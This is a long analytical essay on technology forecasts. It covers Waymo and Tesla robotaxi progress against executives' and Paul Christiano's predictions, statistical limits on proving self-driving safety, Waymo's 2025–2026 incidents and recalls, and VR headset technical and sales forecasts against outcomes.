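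Waymo will probably miss a target of its own. In February its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was on track for more than one million rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch gives a 10% chance that the next official figure will exceed 880,000. In November California barred Waymo from freeways, and the company stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It also filed safety recalls covering 4,488 cars, which indicates the size of its fleet.

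By late October Waymo was in 15 cities, one more than Compton had counted in September. It had also added nearly 250 square miles to five of its existing service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The company reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). These are company targets, like the earlier ones, and call for the same caution.

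Tesla's self-driving service started much later than Musk had promised but has expanded quickly. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and removed them from some cars in January 2026. That month Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Brooks was too dismissive, because by November Tesla was operating without supervisors in the car in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. Its San Francisco Bay Area service still uses safety drivers.

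In Texas, Tesla now has more cars authorised for driverless use than Waymo, with 1,958 in early December against Waymo's 1,297 in mid-November. But authorised cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers. By October, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor since the service began. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in about four days.

### Paul Christiano's bets

The executives gave dates without probabilities, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, attached a probability to his prediction and bet money on it. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available to the public in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets.

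In April 2016 Christiano put the chance at 60%. At that probability, an even $100 bet has an expected profit of only $20. He bet anyway, mainly to take a public position. His estimate fell to 50–60% by mid-2017 and below 50% in 2018.

When the deadline came, only Phoenix clearly qualified, and he lost a dozen bets. They all depended on nearly the same event, so they are closer to one error than to twelve. That one forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.36, somewhat worse than a 50% forecast would have received.

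Looking back in 2023, Christiano thought he should have said 30–40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast, and he had given too little weight to obstacles that experts sensed but couldn't easily explain. But he also thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. If the right answer was 35%, those two forecasts would have the same expected penalty under the Brier score, because each is 25 percentage points away.

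Waymo's later expansion favours Christiano. The service went from one city to ten in about three years, so the count in any given month depended heavily on when that expansion began. He mentions the pandemic, which set back ride-hailing in general, as one of several things that could have gone differently. One could still object that one city out of ten is a wide miss, and that a forecaster who said 10% deserves more credit than this account gives.

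### Checking the 2023 forecast city by city

In the discussion of his lost bets, a reader asked Christiano for a new forecast. His median estimate was that it would take another 2.5 years, until around the end of January 2026, before a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute of posting, and he told readers to take the edit as a sign of how unstable the number was.

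In February 2026 Waymo opened its service to the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists the other six as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. Orlando isn't one of the 50 largest US cities, but the Bay Area service covers two that are, San Francisco and San Jose, so the total is still ten. On this count, Waymo reached the tenth city within about a month of Christiano's median.

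But in the four new cities, Waymo at first let only invited riders book (Associated Press, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). In July 2023, when riders in San Francisco had to join waiting lists, Christiano did not treat the city as open to the public. By the same standard, the table counts a city only once anyone can ride. The 2026 dates come from Taylor's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston* (2026), Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers Dallas, and a later *From the road* post by Waymo.

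| Count | City | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phoenix | 2022, after some suburbs in 2020 |
| 2 | San Francisco | 2024 |
| 3 | Los Angeles | 2024 |
| 4 | Austin | 2025, through Uber |
| 5 | Atlanta | 2025, through Uber |
| 6 | San Jose | November 2025 |
| 7 | Dallas | 4 August 2026 |
| 8 | Houston | August 2026 |
| 9 and 10 | San Antonio and San Diego | 14 October 2026 |

The event therefore happened by 14 October 2026 at the latest, eight and a half months after Christiano's median date. Waymo also operates in Miami and Nashville, and counting them could only move the date earlier. Christiano predicted a wait of 30 months and the actual wait was at most 38 or 39, which is a good result for a forecast he described as unstable. He was still slightly too optimistic, as he had been in 2016.

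Christiano also gave a median of 3.5 years, or about the end of January 2027, for a stricter version in which the service must cover more than half of the commutes in each city. Waymo's suspension of freeway rides makes this version harder to meet, since many commuters use freeways.

### What engineers thought in private

Christiano disputes the common claim that people in the field were wildly optimistic. In 2016, almost everyone he spoke to thought a 50% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought it seemed crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk's statements.

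High valuations are weak evidence of optimism because investors can profit from unlikely successes. If a company would be worth $100 billion after succeeding and nothing otherwise, a 10% chance of success makes it worth about $10 billion, ignoring any discount for the wait. An investor could pay that price while expecting the company to fail.

Three acquaintances are too few to show what most engineers believed, and Christiano probably heard from more sceptics than average because he was looking for people to bet against him. Some engineers were optimistic in public. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, talked about his preteen son never needing a driving licence. But by 2018 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, was publicly calling the technology "really, really hard", as McFarland reports.

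If Christiano's contacts were at all typical, the famous missed dates mostly show what companies announced, and engineers' own forecasts could have been much better. Those forecasts may even have been too pessimistic, if the people who called 50% crazy would have given only a few per cent to an event that happened about three years after the deadline, but nobody wrote their probabilities down.

### Taxis in some cities instead of cars for everyone

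The date in Brin's modest claim was about three years too early, and the dates promised for large fleets were too early by much more. Waymo has about 4,500 cars, whereas Uber had more than one million drivers under contract in 2016.

The executives also said little about where the cars would work. Waymo has had to open one city at a time, so its service in San Francisco, though a real achievement, is no use to someone in a small town in Minnesota. The company has said the technology will take decades to reach the whole world.

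Most people had pictured a car they could own. Wang promised one to Chinese consumers, and Musk told Tesla buyers that their cars would earn money as taxis while they did something else. Owners must still supervise the driving software Tesla sells them, though Tesla now says they will be able to add their cars to its taxi network in 2027. Zimmer predicted in 2015 that taxis would end car ownership, which hasn't happened either.

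Costs help explain why taxis came first. One of Google's test cars cost around $170,000 in 2016, according to Griffith's source, and the company needed to cut that to below $30,000. Few families would pay the higher price to avoid driving to work. A driverless taxi can spread the cost over many passengers each day and save a driver's pay, which took about 75% of Uber's income at the time. A taxi company can also keep its cars away from roads and weather they can't handle, while someone who buys a car expects to use it anywhere.

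The executives were right that the technology was feasible. Waymo now gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week with nobody at the wheel, and by its own analysis its cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Several companies gave up after a competitor had shown that the service could work. When Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022, Waymo had been carrying passengers around Phoenix without drivers for two years.

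## Why rare events delayed self-driving cars

Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software team, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's test cars. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the car drove perfectly and that he had thought the technology was very close. But Google's project did not offer driverless rides to the public until 2020, and then only near Phoenix.

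Karpathy's ride showed that the car could handle ordinary traffic on an ordinary day, but it was much too short to show how often the car would hurt someone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives American rates for 2013 that work out at one reported injury every 1.3 million miles and one death every 92 million. A car that injured people a hundred times as often as human drivers do would still have completed almost every ride like Karpathy's without injuring anyone.

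### How many miles would prove a car safe

Suppose a car has a probability r of causing a death in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. If that chance is below 5% and the car nevertheless drives n miles without a death, its testers can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is lower than r. For any confidence level C, they need e^(−rn) to be no more than 1 − C, which gives the required distance:

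n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a self-driving car must drive, without a death, about three times as far as human drivers go on average between deaths, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Human drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the car must drive about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

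Google had only 55 cars at the time, and they had driven 1.3 million miles in six years without a fatal crash. By the same formula, this ruled out only death rates more than about 200 times the human rate. A flawless 20-mile demonstration is even weaker evidence, since it rules out only cars that fail more than about once every seven miles.

These are the most favourable cases, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. To have an 80% chance of showing that its cars' death rate was 20% lower than the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them. Companies would also need simulations, staged tests and small pilot services. A company that had built a car as safe as a human driver in 2016 would therefore have had no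 direct way to show it.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, about as many as the 275-million-mile calculation requires. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets. The company's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers.

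The evidence on injuries is strong. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in reported injuries, and larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers. The overall reduction was 76%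 in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The researchers classified the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage, which it publishes voluntarily.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

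The evidence on deaths is much weaker, even though 271 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million. RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. It reports 95% fewer crashes in which someone was killed or seriously injured, which implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. If one of the three was fatal, passing RAND's test would take about 435 million miles. If two were, it would take about 580 million.

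Waymo may be able to settle the question in about 2027, when it would reach 580 million miles at its recent pace of 6 million miles a week. If its cars' true death rate is 80% below the human rate, in line with the result for injuries, the fleet would have about an 87% chance of driving that far with no more than two deaths. The date is rough because RAND used a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads.

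The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers cars running software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 until it issued a new version on 5 November. On 22 September one of these cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The August software apparently introduced the fault, so millions of safe miles on earlier versions could not have revealed it.

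### The curse of rarity

Dangerous events are also hard to learn from because they are rare. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to determine whether a car is safe. Examples from Waymo's recalls include school buses and deep water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) warns that on faster roads the cars may slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

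In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain why machine learning has trouble with rare events. Engineers train a neural network on batches of examples. After each batch, the training program estimates which small change to the network would improve its results, and makes that change. But most driving data show routine driving, such as one car following another. On average, these examples contribute almost nothing to the car's handling of emergencies, and their random variation makes the estimate less precise.

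If one video clip in a million shows a near miss, a batch of 10,000 clips has a 99% chance of containing none. Liu and Feng prove that when a fraction p of the data is safety-critical, an estimate made from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of one made from the critical part alone. With p at one in a million, engineers would need about a million times as much data to get an equally precise estimate. The proof assumes that ordinary clips vary as much as critical ones. Liu and Feng think this is most plausible early in training, so the difference may be smaller for a network that already drives well.

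To train a network only on dangerous moments, engineers need examples of near misses in which the driver did the right thing, as well as crashes, and they have to find these near misses among millions of uneventful miles. They must also avoid making the car too cautious, because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag endangers the traffic behind it.

Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that self-driving cars were still much less safe than human drivers. Judging by Waymo's injury figures, that is no longer true of its cars, so the rarity of dangerous events evidently slowed progress but didn't stop it.

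### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work of removing these failures a "march of nines". A car that handles 90% of situations correctly has one nine, and one that handles 99% has two. Each new nine cuts failures tenfold and, in Karpathy's experience, takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

Suppose a demonstration car makes a serious mistake once every 100 miles. Its makers want no more than one such mistake per million miles before they remove the safety driver, so they need to cut the rate of serious mistakes tenfold, four times over.

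| Miles per serious mistake | Original mistakes removed | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 100% |

Suppose engineers must cut a self-driving car's mistakes tenfold four times between the first demonstration and the launch of a service. After two cuts, they have removed 99% of the mistakes, and a visitor could ride in the car every day for a month without seeing one. If each cut takes two years, the service is still four years away. A forecaster who saw only the demonstration would have had to guess both how many cuts remained and how long each would take. The wait from the first demonstration is four years if each cut takes one year and twelve if each takes three.

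The idea that each nine takes equal work is one engineer's rule of thumb, and the actual work could rise or fall from one nine to the next. Liu and Feng expect it to rise as the remaining events become rarer. But a larger fleet encounters rare events more often. Google's test cars would have met a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in their first six years, while Waymo's fleet now meets one about six times a week. A company that already runs a large service may therefore reach later nines faster, even if each takes just as much engineering.

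### How a service can start before the long tail is solved

Waymo opened its service long before its cars could handle everything. It kept them away from some rare events and had people help with others.

Waymo chooses where its cars go. According to a Waymo filing, California authorises its service only within a mapped area, which the state enlarged in November 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that even before the recent suspension, the company allowed freeway driving in only five of its operating areas. Waymo also makes detailed maps of the streets before it opens a service. Because the lanes and traffic signals are already on the map, the software can focus on whatever moves or has changed.

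For some of the remaining situations, the car can ask its remote staff for advice and slow down or stop while it waits, which turns a potentially dangerous mistake into a delay. Suppose a car meets something its software can't handle once every 1,000 miles, and in 999 out of 1,000 such cases it detects the problem, stops safely and gets an answer. It will then make an unassisted mistake only once in a million miles. Without remote help, engineers would have to make the software 1,000 times more reliable to reach that rate.

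A self-driving car can get human help only if it detects that it needs help and somebody is free to answer. During the San Francisco power cut, too few people were available to answer, and on the freeways some cars failed to detect the problem.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes checked with remote staff first. Waymo later said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small.

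One broken traffic signal leads to an occasional request, but when signals fail across a whole city, requests arrive faster than staff can answer them and the queue grows quickly. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last will wait another half an hour. The waiting cars also block others, which can lead to more requests.

Hiring more staff would help, but if a company hired enough for the worst day of the year, most of them would be idle on other days. Waymo said it would instead give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections with unlit traffic lights less hesitantly.

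RAND's formula treats each mile as an independent trial, like a coin toss. But a power cut affects every car in a city at once, so a fleet with an excellent average record over millions of miles can still fail badly in a single afternoon.

### The freeway incidents of 2026

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones six times in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

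Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. It suspended freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. New software recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

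The problem came back on 5 November, when three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet twice, once over closed freeway lanes and once over cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

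Waymo's cars share their software, so seven of them could make the same kind of mistake on the same day, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt on Route 101.

The company's safety record doesn't address the regulator's concern either. Its published comparison excludes freeways, and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to its count of injury crashes, so someone who looked only at those figures would have had no warning of the suspension.

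Before it lifts the restriction, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Under RAND's formula, Waymo would need to drive about three million freeway miles without entering a closed lane to show with 95% confidence that its cars do so less than once every million miles. It can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but that is slower and more expensive than running a driverless service. Simulated construction zones could reduce the mileage needed if they resemble the real ones that the software mishandled.

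### Whether better software would have arrived sooner

*Autonomy 2.0*, a 2021 paper by Jain, Del Pero and colleagues at Lyft, argued instead that self-driving cars were delayed because the industry had chosen methods that could not cope with the long tail of rare events.

By then, neural networks identified objects and predicted how they would move, but engineers still wrote the rules for what the car did next. The planning software scored possible paths on factors such as comfort, distance from other vehicles and obedience to traffic rules, then chose the one with the best score. When the car handled a new situation badly, an engineer added another term to the score or changed the weights of existing terms. Adjusting the system for a new city could take years of staff time.

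Testing was also slow. A road test could take days or weeks to arrange, and engineers could never repeat it exactly. They could replay a recorded drive on a computer, but the other vehicles in the recording did not react to changes in how the car drove. If the new software drove more slowly than the original car had, the vehicle behind would appear to run into it.

Jain and colleagues proposed training the planning software on recordings of human driving and building simulators in which other vehicles react to the car. Engineers could then improve the car by collecting more data instead of writing more rules. On this account, the long delay came largely from a poor choice of method.

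Jain and colleagues estimated that capturing the long tail of rare events would take hundreds of millions of miles of recordings, because most driving is uneventful. They wanted ordinary cars with cheap cameras to collect the data, since no company could afford a large enough dedicated fleet. Liu and Feng's analysis suggests that a network would learn little about emergencies even from this much data unless engineers could pick out the critical moments.

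Later systems partly support the proposal. In early 2024 Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with neural networks trained on video from its customers' cars. Its robotaxi service has since spread to new cities much faster than Waymo's did at first. Waymo has also adopted large learned models, though it has kept its laser sensors and detailed maps.

But learning from data hasn't removed the need for extremely high reliability. More than two years after the change, Tesla owners must still supervise the software. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 3.3 million miles unsupervised by October 2026. Even if nobody had died, that distance would be too short to rule out a death rate about 80 times that of human drivers. Waymo's cars still drove into construction zones, even though far more of their software was learned from data than Lyft's engineers had described in 2021.

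The number of nines of reliability a self-driving car needs depends on how rarely human drivers crash, which is the same whatever software a company uses. Better methods can shorten the time each nine takes, and hand-written rules probably delayed the industry by some years.

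## Virtual reality: headsets improved and mass use did not follow

On 25 March 2014 Facebook agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a two-year-old company developing virtual reality (VR) headsets. A VR headset holds a screen and a lens in front of each eye and changes the picture as the wearer's head turns, so the wearer seems to be inside the scene. Oculus had not yet sold a consumer product, although developers had ordered more than 75,000 test kits. Facebook (2014) called VR "a strong candidate to emerge as the next social and communications platform". Chapman (2014) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the purchase as a long-term bet on the "next major computing platform that will come after mobile".

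Over the next few years, Oculus's chief scientist forecast what headsets would be able to do, and banks and analysts forecast how many people would buy them. Most of the technical forecasts came true on time or a few years late, while some of the sales forecasts were nearly 20 times too high.

### How sharp a headset looks

The number of pixels on a headset's screen doesn't tell buyers how sharp the picture will look, because the lenses spread those pixels across a wide view. Engineers therefore divide the pixels across one eye's screen by the width of the view in degrees. The Oculus Rift, released in 2016, had 1,080 pixels across for each eye, according to Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Predicts the Next 5 Years of VR Technology*, and Wareable gives the view in that year's headsets as 90 degrees:

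1,080 pixels ÷ 90 degrees = 12 pixels per degree

Someone with normal sight can make out details about one-sixtieth of a degree across, so a picture needs about 60 pixels per degree to look as sharp as the real world. People also see much more than 90 degrees. A 140-degree view at 60 pixels per degree needs 8,400 pixels across for each eye. If the view is as tall as it is wide, that makes about 71 million pixels per eye, 54 times as many as the Rift had.

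Sharpness matters most for text. A virtual desktop monitor that fills 50 degrees of the wearer's view would be only 600 pixels wide in the Rift, too coarse for small print. It would need about 3,000 pixels across to look real.

Published figures vary, partly because lenses pack pixels more densely in the middle of the view. Michael Abrash, Oculus's chief scientist, said 2016 headsets had 15 pixels per degree and put the limit of human sight at 120 pixels per degree, which would double the figure of 8,400.

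### Michael Abrash's forecasts for 2021

In October 2016 Abrash told a developers' conference what headsets would be like in five years. According to Road to VR, he expected about 4,000 × 4,000 pixels for each eye, twice as many pixels per degree, a 140-degree view and a focus that varied with distance.

Drawing that many pixels would take about 12 times as much work as on the Rift, so Abrash relied on a shortcut called foveated rendering. The eye sees fine detail only in a small central area, so a computer that tracks where the wearer is looking can draw that area sharply and the rest roughly. But this requires excellent eye tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Abrash Predicts The Future Of VR* explains that such tracking is difficult because pupils differ between people and change shape as the eye moves. Abrash called it the riskiest of his predictions.

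The table compares his forecasts with headsets on sale in 2021 and 2026. The best-selling headset of 2021 was the Quest 2 from Meta, which changed its name from Facebook that year. IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021* reports that the Quest 2 made up 78% of shipments. Smaller makers such as Varjo and Pimax sold more advanced headsets to businesses and enthusiasts.

| Forecast for 2021 | Headsets on sale in 2021 | Headsets on sale in 2026 |
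|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 × 4,000 pixels per eye | Missed; the Quest 2 had 1,832 × 1,920 | Nearly met by Samsung's Galaxy XR, with 3,552 × 3,840 |
| 30 pixels per degree | About 20 on the Quest 2; met by the Varjo Aero, at about $2,000 | About 25 on the Quest 3; met by Apple's Vision Pro, with about 34 |
| 140-degree view | Met only by specialist headsets such as Pimax's | The same; the Quest 3 and Galaxy XR offer about 110 |
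| Variable focus | Missed | Missed by Meta, Apple and Samsung |
| Eye tracking good enough for foveated rendering | Specialist headsets only | Met by the Vision Pro and Galaxy XR, but absent from the Quest 3 |
| No cable | Met by the Quest 2 | Met |
| Hand tracking as standard | Met by the Quest 2 | Met |
| Lighter headsets | Missed; the Quest 2 weighed 503 grams and the Rift 470 | Missed by the Quest 3, at 515 grams; some headsets wired to a computer are far lighter |

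At least one leading headset now meets or nearly meets five of Abrash's eight forecasts in the table. He came much closer than Kurzweil, who had expected VR glasses and contact lenses by 2019. Abrash was sometimes right for the wrong reason. He thought headsets would need foveated rendering to work without a cable, but Oculus removed the cable without it by putting a phone-class processor in the headset and accepting simpler graphics.

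Abrash reviewed his own predictions in 2018 and said that most of the technology would reach consumers "a year later than I thought" (UploadVR, *Mixing Realities, True Haptics And Photorealistic Humans*, 2018). His revised timing was about right for eye tracking, which Meta first sold in the Quest Pro in October 2022.

Abrash was too confident about the optics. Facebook had just shown Half Dome, a prototype with a 140-degree view and variable focus. He said it had achieved two of his three display predictions three years early, and that the third, a sharper screen, would be straightforward. Eight years later, Apple and Samsung sell headsets with the sharper screen, but neither company offers the 140-degree view or variable focus.

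### Why optics improved more slowly than chips

Chipmakers improved their products for decades by shrinking the parts. This helped make headset screens sharper. The Vision Pro's displays, for example, are built on silicon with chipmaking methods. Mass production makes lenses cheaper, but they can't shrink in the same way because they have to suit the size and spacing of the wearer's eyes, and light has to travel far enough to form a clear image.

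Improving one feature of a headset often makes another worse. A screen that spreads 4,000 pixels over 100 degrees gives the wearer 40 pixels per degree, but only 29 if it spreads them over 140 degrees. Pancake lenses fold the path of the light by reflecting it back and forth, which allows a thinner headset. But Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Dives Deep Into the Near Future* reports Abrash's warning that they cannot provide both a very wide view and a compact headset.

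Pancake lenses also waste light. In the usual design, light passes through a half-silvered mirror and later reflects off the same mirror, losing half its brightness each time. At most a quarter reaches the eye, so the screen has to be at least four times as bright, which drains the battery faster and produces more heat.

Heat and weight also limit a headset's computing power. The Quest 3's battery stores about 19 watt-hours and lasts about two hours, so the headset runs on roughly nine watts. A desktop graphics card can use several hundred watts and has large fans to cool it. Engineers could fit a bigger battery, but it would add weight. Apple moved the Vision Pro's battery into a pocket-sized pack on a cable, and the headset still weighs more than the Quest 3.

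The hardest problem is that headsets separate two things the eyes normally do together. When people look at something close, their eyes turn inward and the lens in each eye changes shape to focus at the same distance. A headset can make the eyes turn inward correctly by showing each one a slightly different picture, but the picture stays at one optical distance, which was two metres for the headsets of 2016, according to Wareable.

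Opticians measure focusing effort in dioptres, which are one divided by the distance in metres. When a wearer looks at a virtual cup half a metre away, the eyes turn inward for an object at 2 dioptres but must focus at 0.5 to see it sharply. This mismatch of 1.5 dioptres, about the strength of weak reading glasses, can cause blur and eye strain. For a virtual tree four metres away, the mismatch is only 0.25, so the conflict is worst for objects within reach. Abrash said in a talk quoted by UploadVR (2019) that even perfect hand tracking would leave people handling blurry objects.

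Meta's *Half Dome Updates* explains that Half Dome reduced the conflict by tracking the eyes and moving the screens. The design adds motors to a device that is already too heavy, and any eye-tracking error puts the picture out of focus. In Meta's *Introducing the Team Behind Half Dome*, Brian Wheelwright, an optical scientist on the project, said its core "isn't optics—it's optomechanics". Later prototypes replaced the moving parts with electronic lenses, but Meta hasn't sold those either.

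### What analysts expected people to buy

In January 2016 Goldman Sachs published three scenarios for 2025, covering both VR and augmented reality (AR), which adds digital images to the wearer's view of the real world.

| Scenario for 2025 | Hardware revenue | Software revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | $110 billion | $72 billion | $182 billion |
| Base case | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
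| Slow adoption | $15 billion | $8 billion | $23 billion |

Goldman's analysts projected in their base case that companies would ship 125 million headsets in 2025. They considered this cautious because it assumed far slower adoption than that of smartphones or tablets.

The research firm IDC was more optimistic. In April 2016 it forecast that shipments would pass 110 million in 2020 (TelecomTV, 2016), made up of 64.8 million VR and 45.6 million AR devices (ARN, 2016). Within nine months IDC had cut its 2020 forecast to 76 million, according to Campus Technology's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Shipments to Double Each Year Through 2020* (2017).

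IDC later counted 11.2 million headsets in 2021, 92.1% more than the year before, so the figure for 2020 was about 5.8 million. Its first forecast was 19 times that figure, and its revised forecast was 13 times. Some of the error came from cheap plastic viewers that used a phone as the screen. These made up much of the market in 2016, but manufacturers soon abandoned them.

The jump in 2021 led to another bad forecast. Virtual Reality Times' *Survey* (2022) reports that IDC expected shipments of up to 50 million in 2026. Shipments fell 20.9% in 2022, to 8.8 million. IDC's *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (2023) lists a lack of mass-market adoption among the reasons.

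By 2025 the market was far below Goldman's base case of 125 million devices. Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expected shipments to fall 12% in 2026, to 6.2 million. That implies about 7 million in 2025, one-eighteenth of Goldman's figure, even though Omdia includes glasses that work as a portable screen. Those devices would have had to sell for an average of more than $2,100 to reach the $15 billion of Goldman's slow scenario. Meta, which dominated the market, sold its cheapest Quest for $300. Goldman attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but their range was too narrow, because even the slow one was too high.

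In October 2017 Zuckerberg set a goal of getting one billion people into VR. Vanian (2017) noted in *Facebook Introduces Another Oculus Virtual Reality Headset* that Zuckerberg gave no date, so the goal can't be counted as missed. At the 2025 sales rate, selling a billion headsets would take about 140 years.

### The market in 2026

Shipments fell further in the first half of 2026. *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (Sellers, 2026) reports Omdia's count of 1.9 million devices. Glasses made up about a quarter of these, compared with a tenth a year earlier, so headset shipments roughly halved, from about 2.8 million to 1.4 million. To reach Omdia's June forecast for the year, manufacturers would have to ship more headsets in the second half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025.

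Other firms found smaller declines. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that VR shipments fell 18% in the second quarter. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports a 22% fall for mixed-reality headsets, which use cameras to show the wearer's surroundings, and a 38% fall for purely VR headsets. IDC's total for all devices rose 5% because IDC counted many more display glasses than Omdia did.

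Meta raised its prices in April to cover more expensive memory chips, so part of this year's fall may be temporary. But Omdia had already recorded four years of decline by 2025.

Meta has spent heavily to bring headsets into mass use. Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses, had revenue of $443 million and an operating loss of $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Meta can afford the losses because its total revenue that quarter was $64.6 billion (Meta, 2026). The company expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. These sums include research on glasses, so they overstate what Meta has spent on VR.

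### Why owners stopped using their headsets

Many buyers stop using their headsets, so sales figures overstate use. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, citing people familiar with the matter, that more than half of Quest headsets were no longer in use six months after purchase. In a survey of American teenagers by the investment bank Piper Sandler in spring 2023, 29% owned a VR device, but only 4% of those owners, or just over 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, used it daily. Both figures are more than three years old and don't cover the latest headsets, but they are consistent with each other and with the fall in sales since then.

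The rate at which people give up VR limits how many users it can have. Suppose companies sell S headsets a year to new users, and a fraction d of all users gives up each year. The number of users stops growing at S/d, when as many people leave as join. If half give up each year, the record sales of 2021 could support only about 22 million users, however long they continued. Keeping a billion users at that rate would take sales of 500 million headsets a year. More people might buy a headset with a sharper screen, but the audience won't grow for long unless they also keep using it.

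Most people have few reasons to use a headset every day. Qiran Ju, an analyst at Omdia, said that bulky headsets "struggle to demonstrate everyday utility for mainstream consumers". People can use a phone for thirty seconds in a queue, but to use a headset they have to find a clear space, put it on and shut out everyone else in the room. Someone looking after a small child can't do that for long. Some people also feel sick when the picture moves and their body doesn't, and half a kilogram on the face gets uncomfortable.

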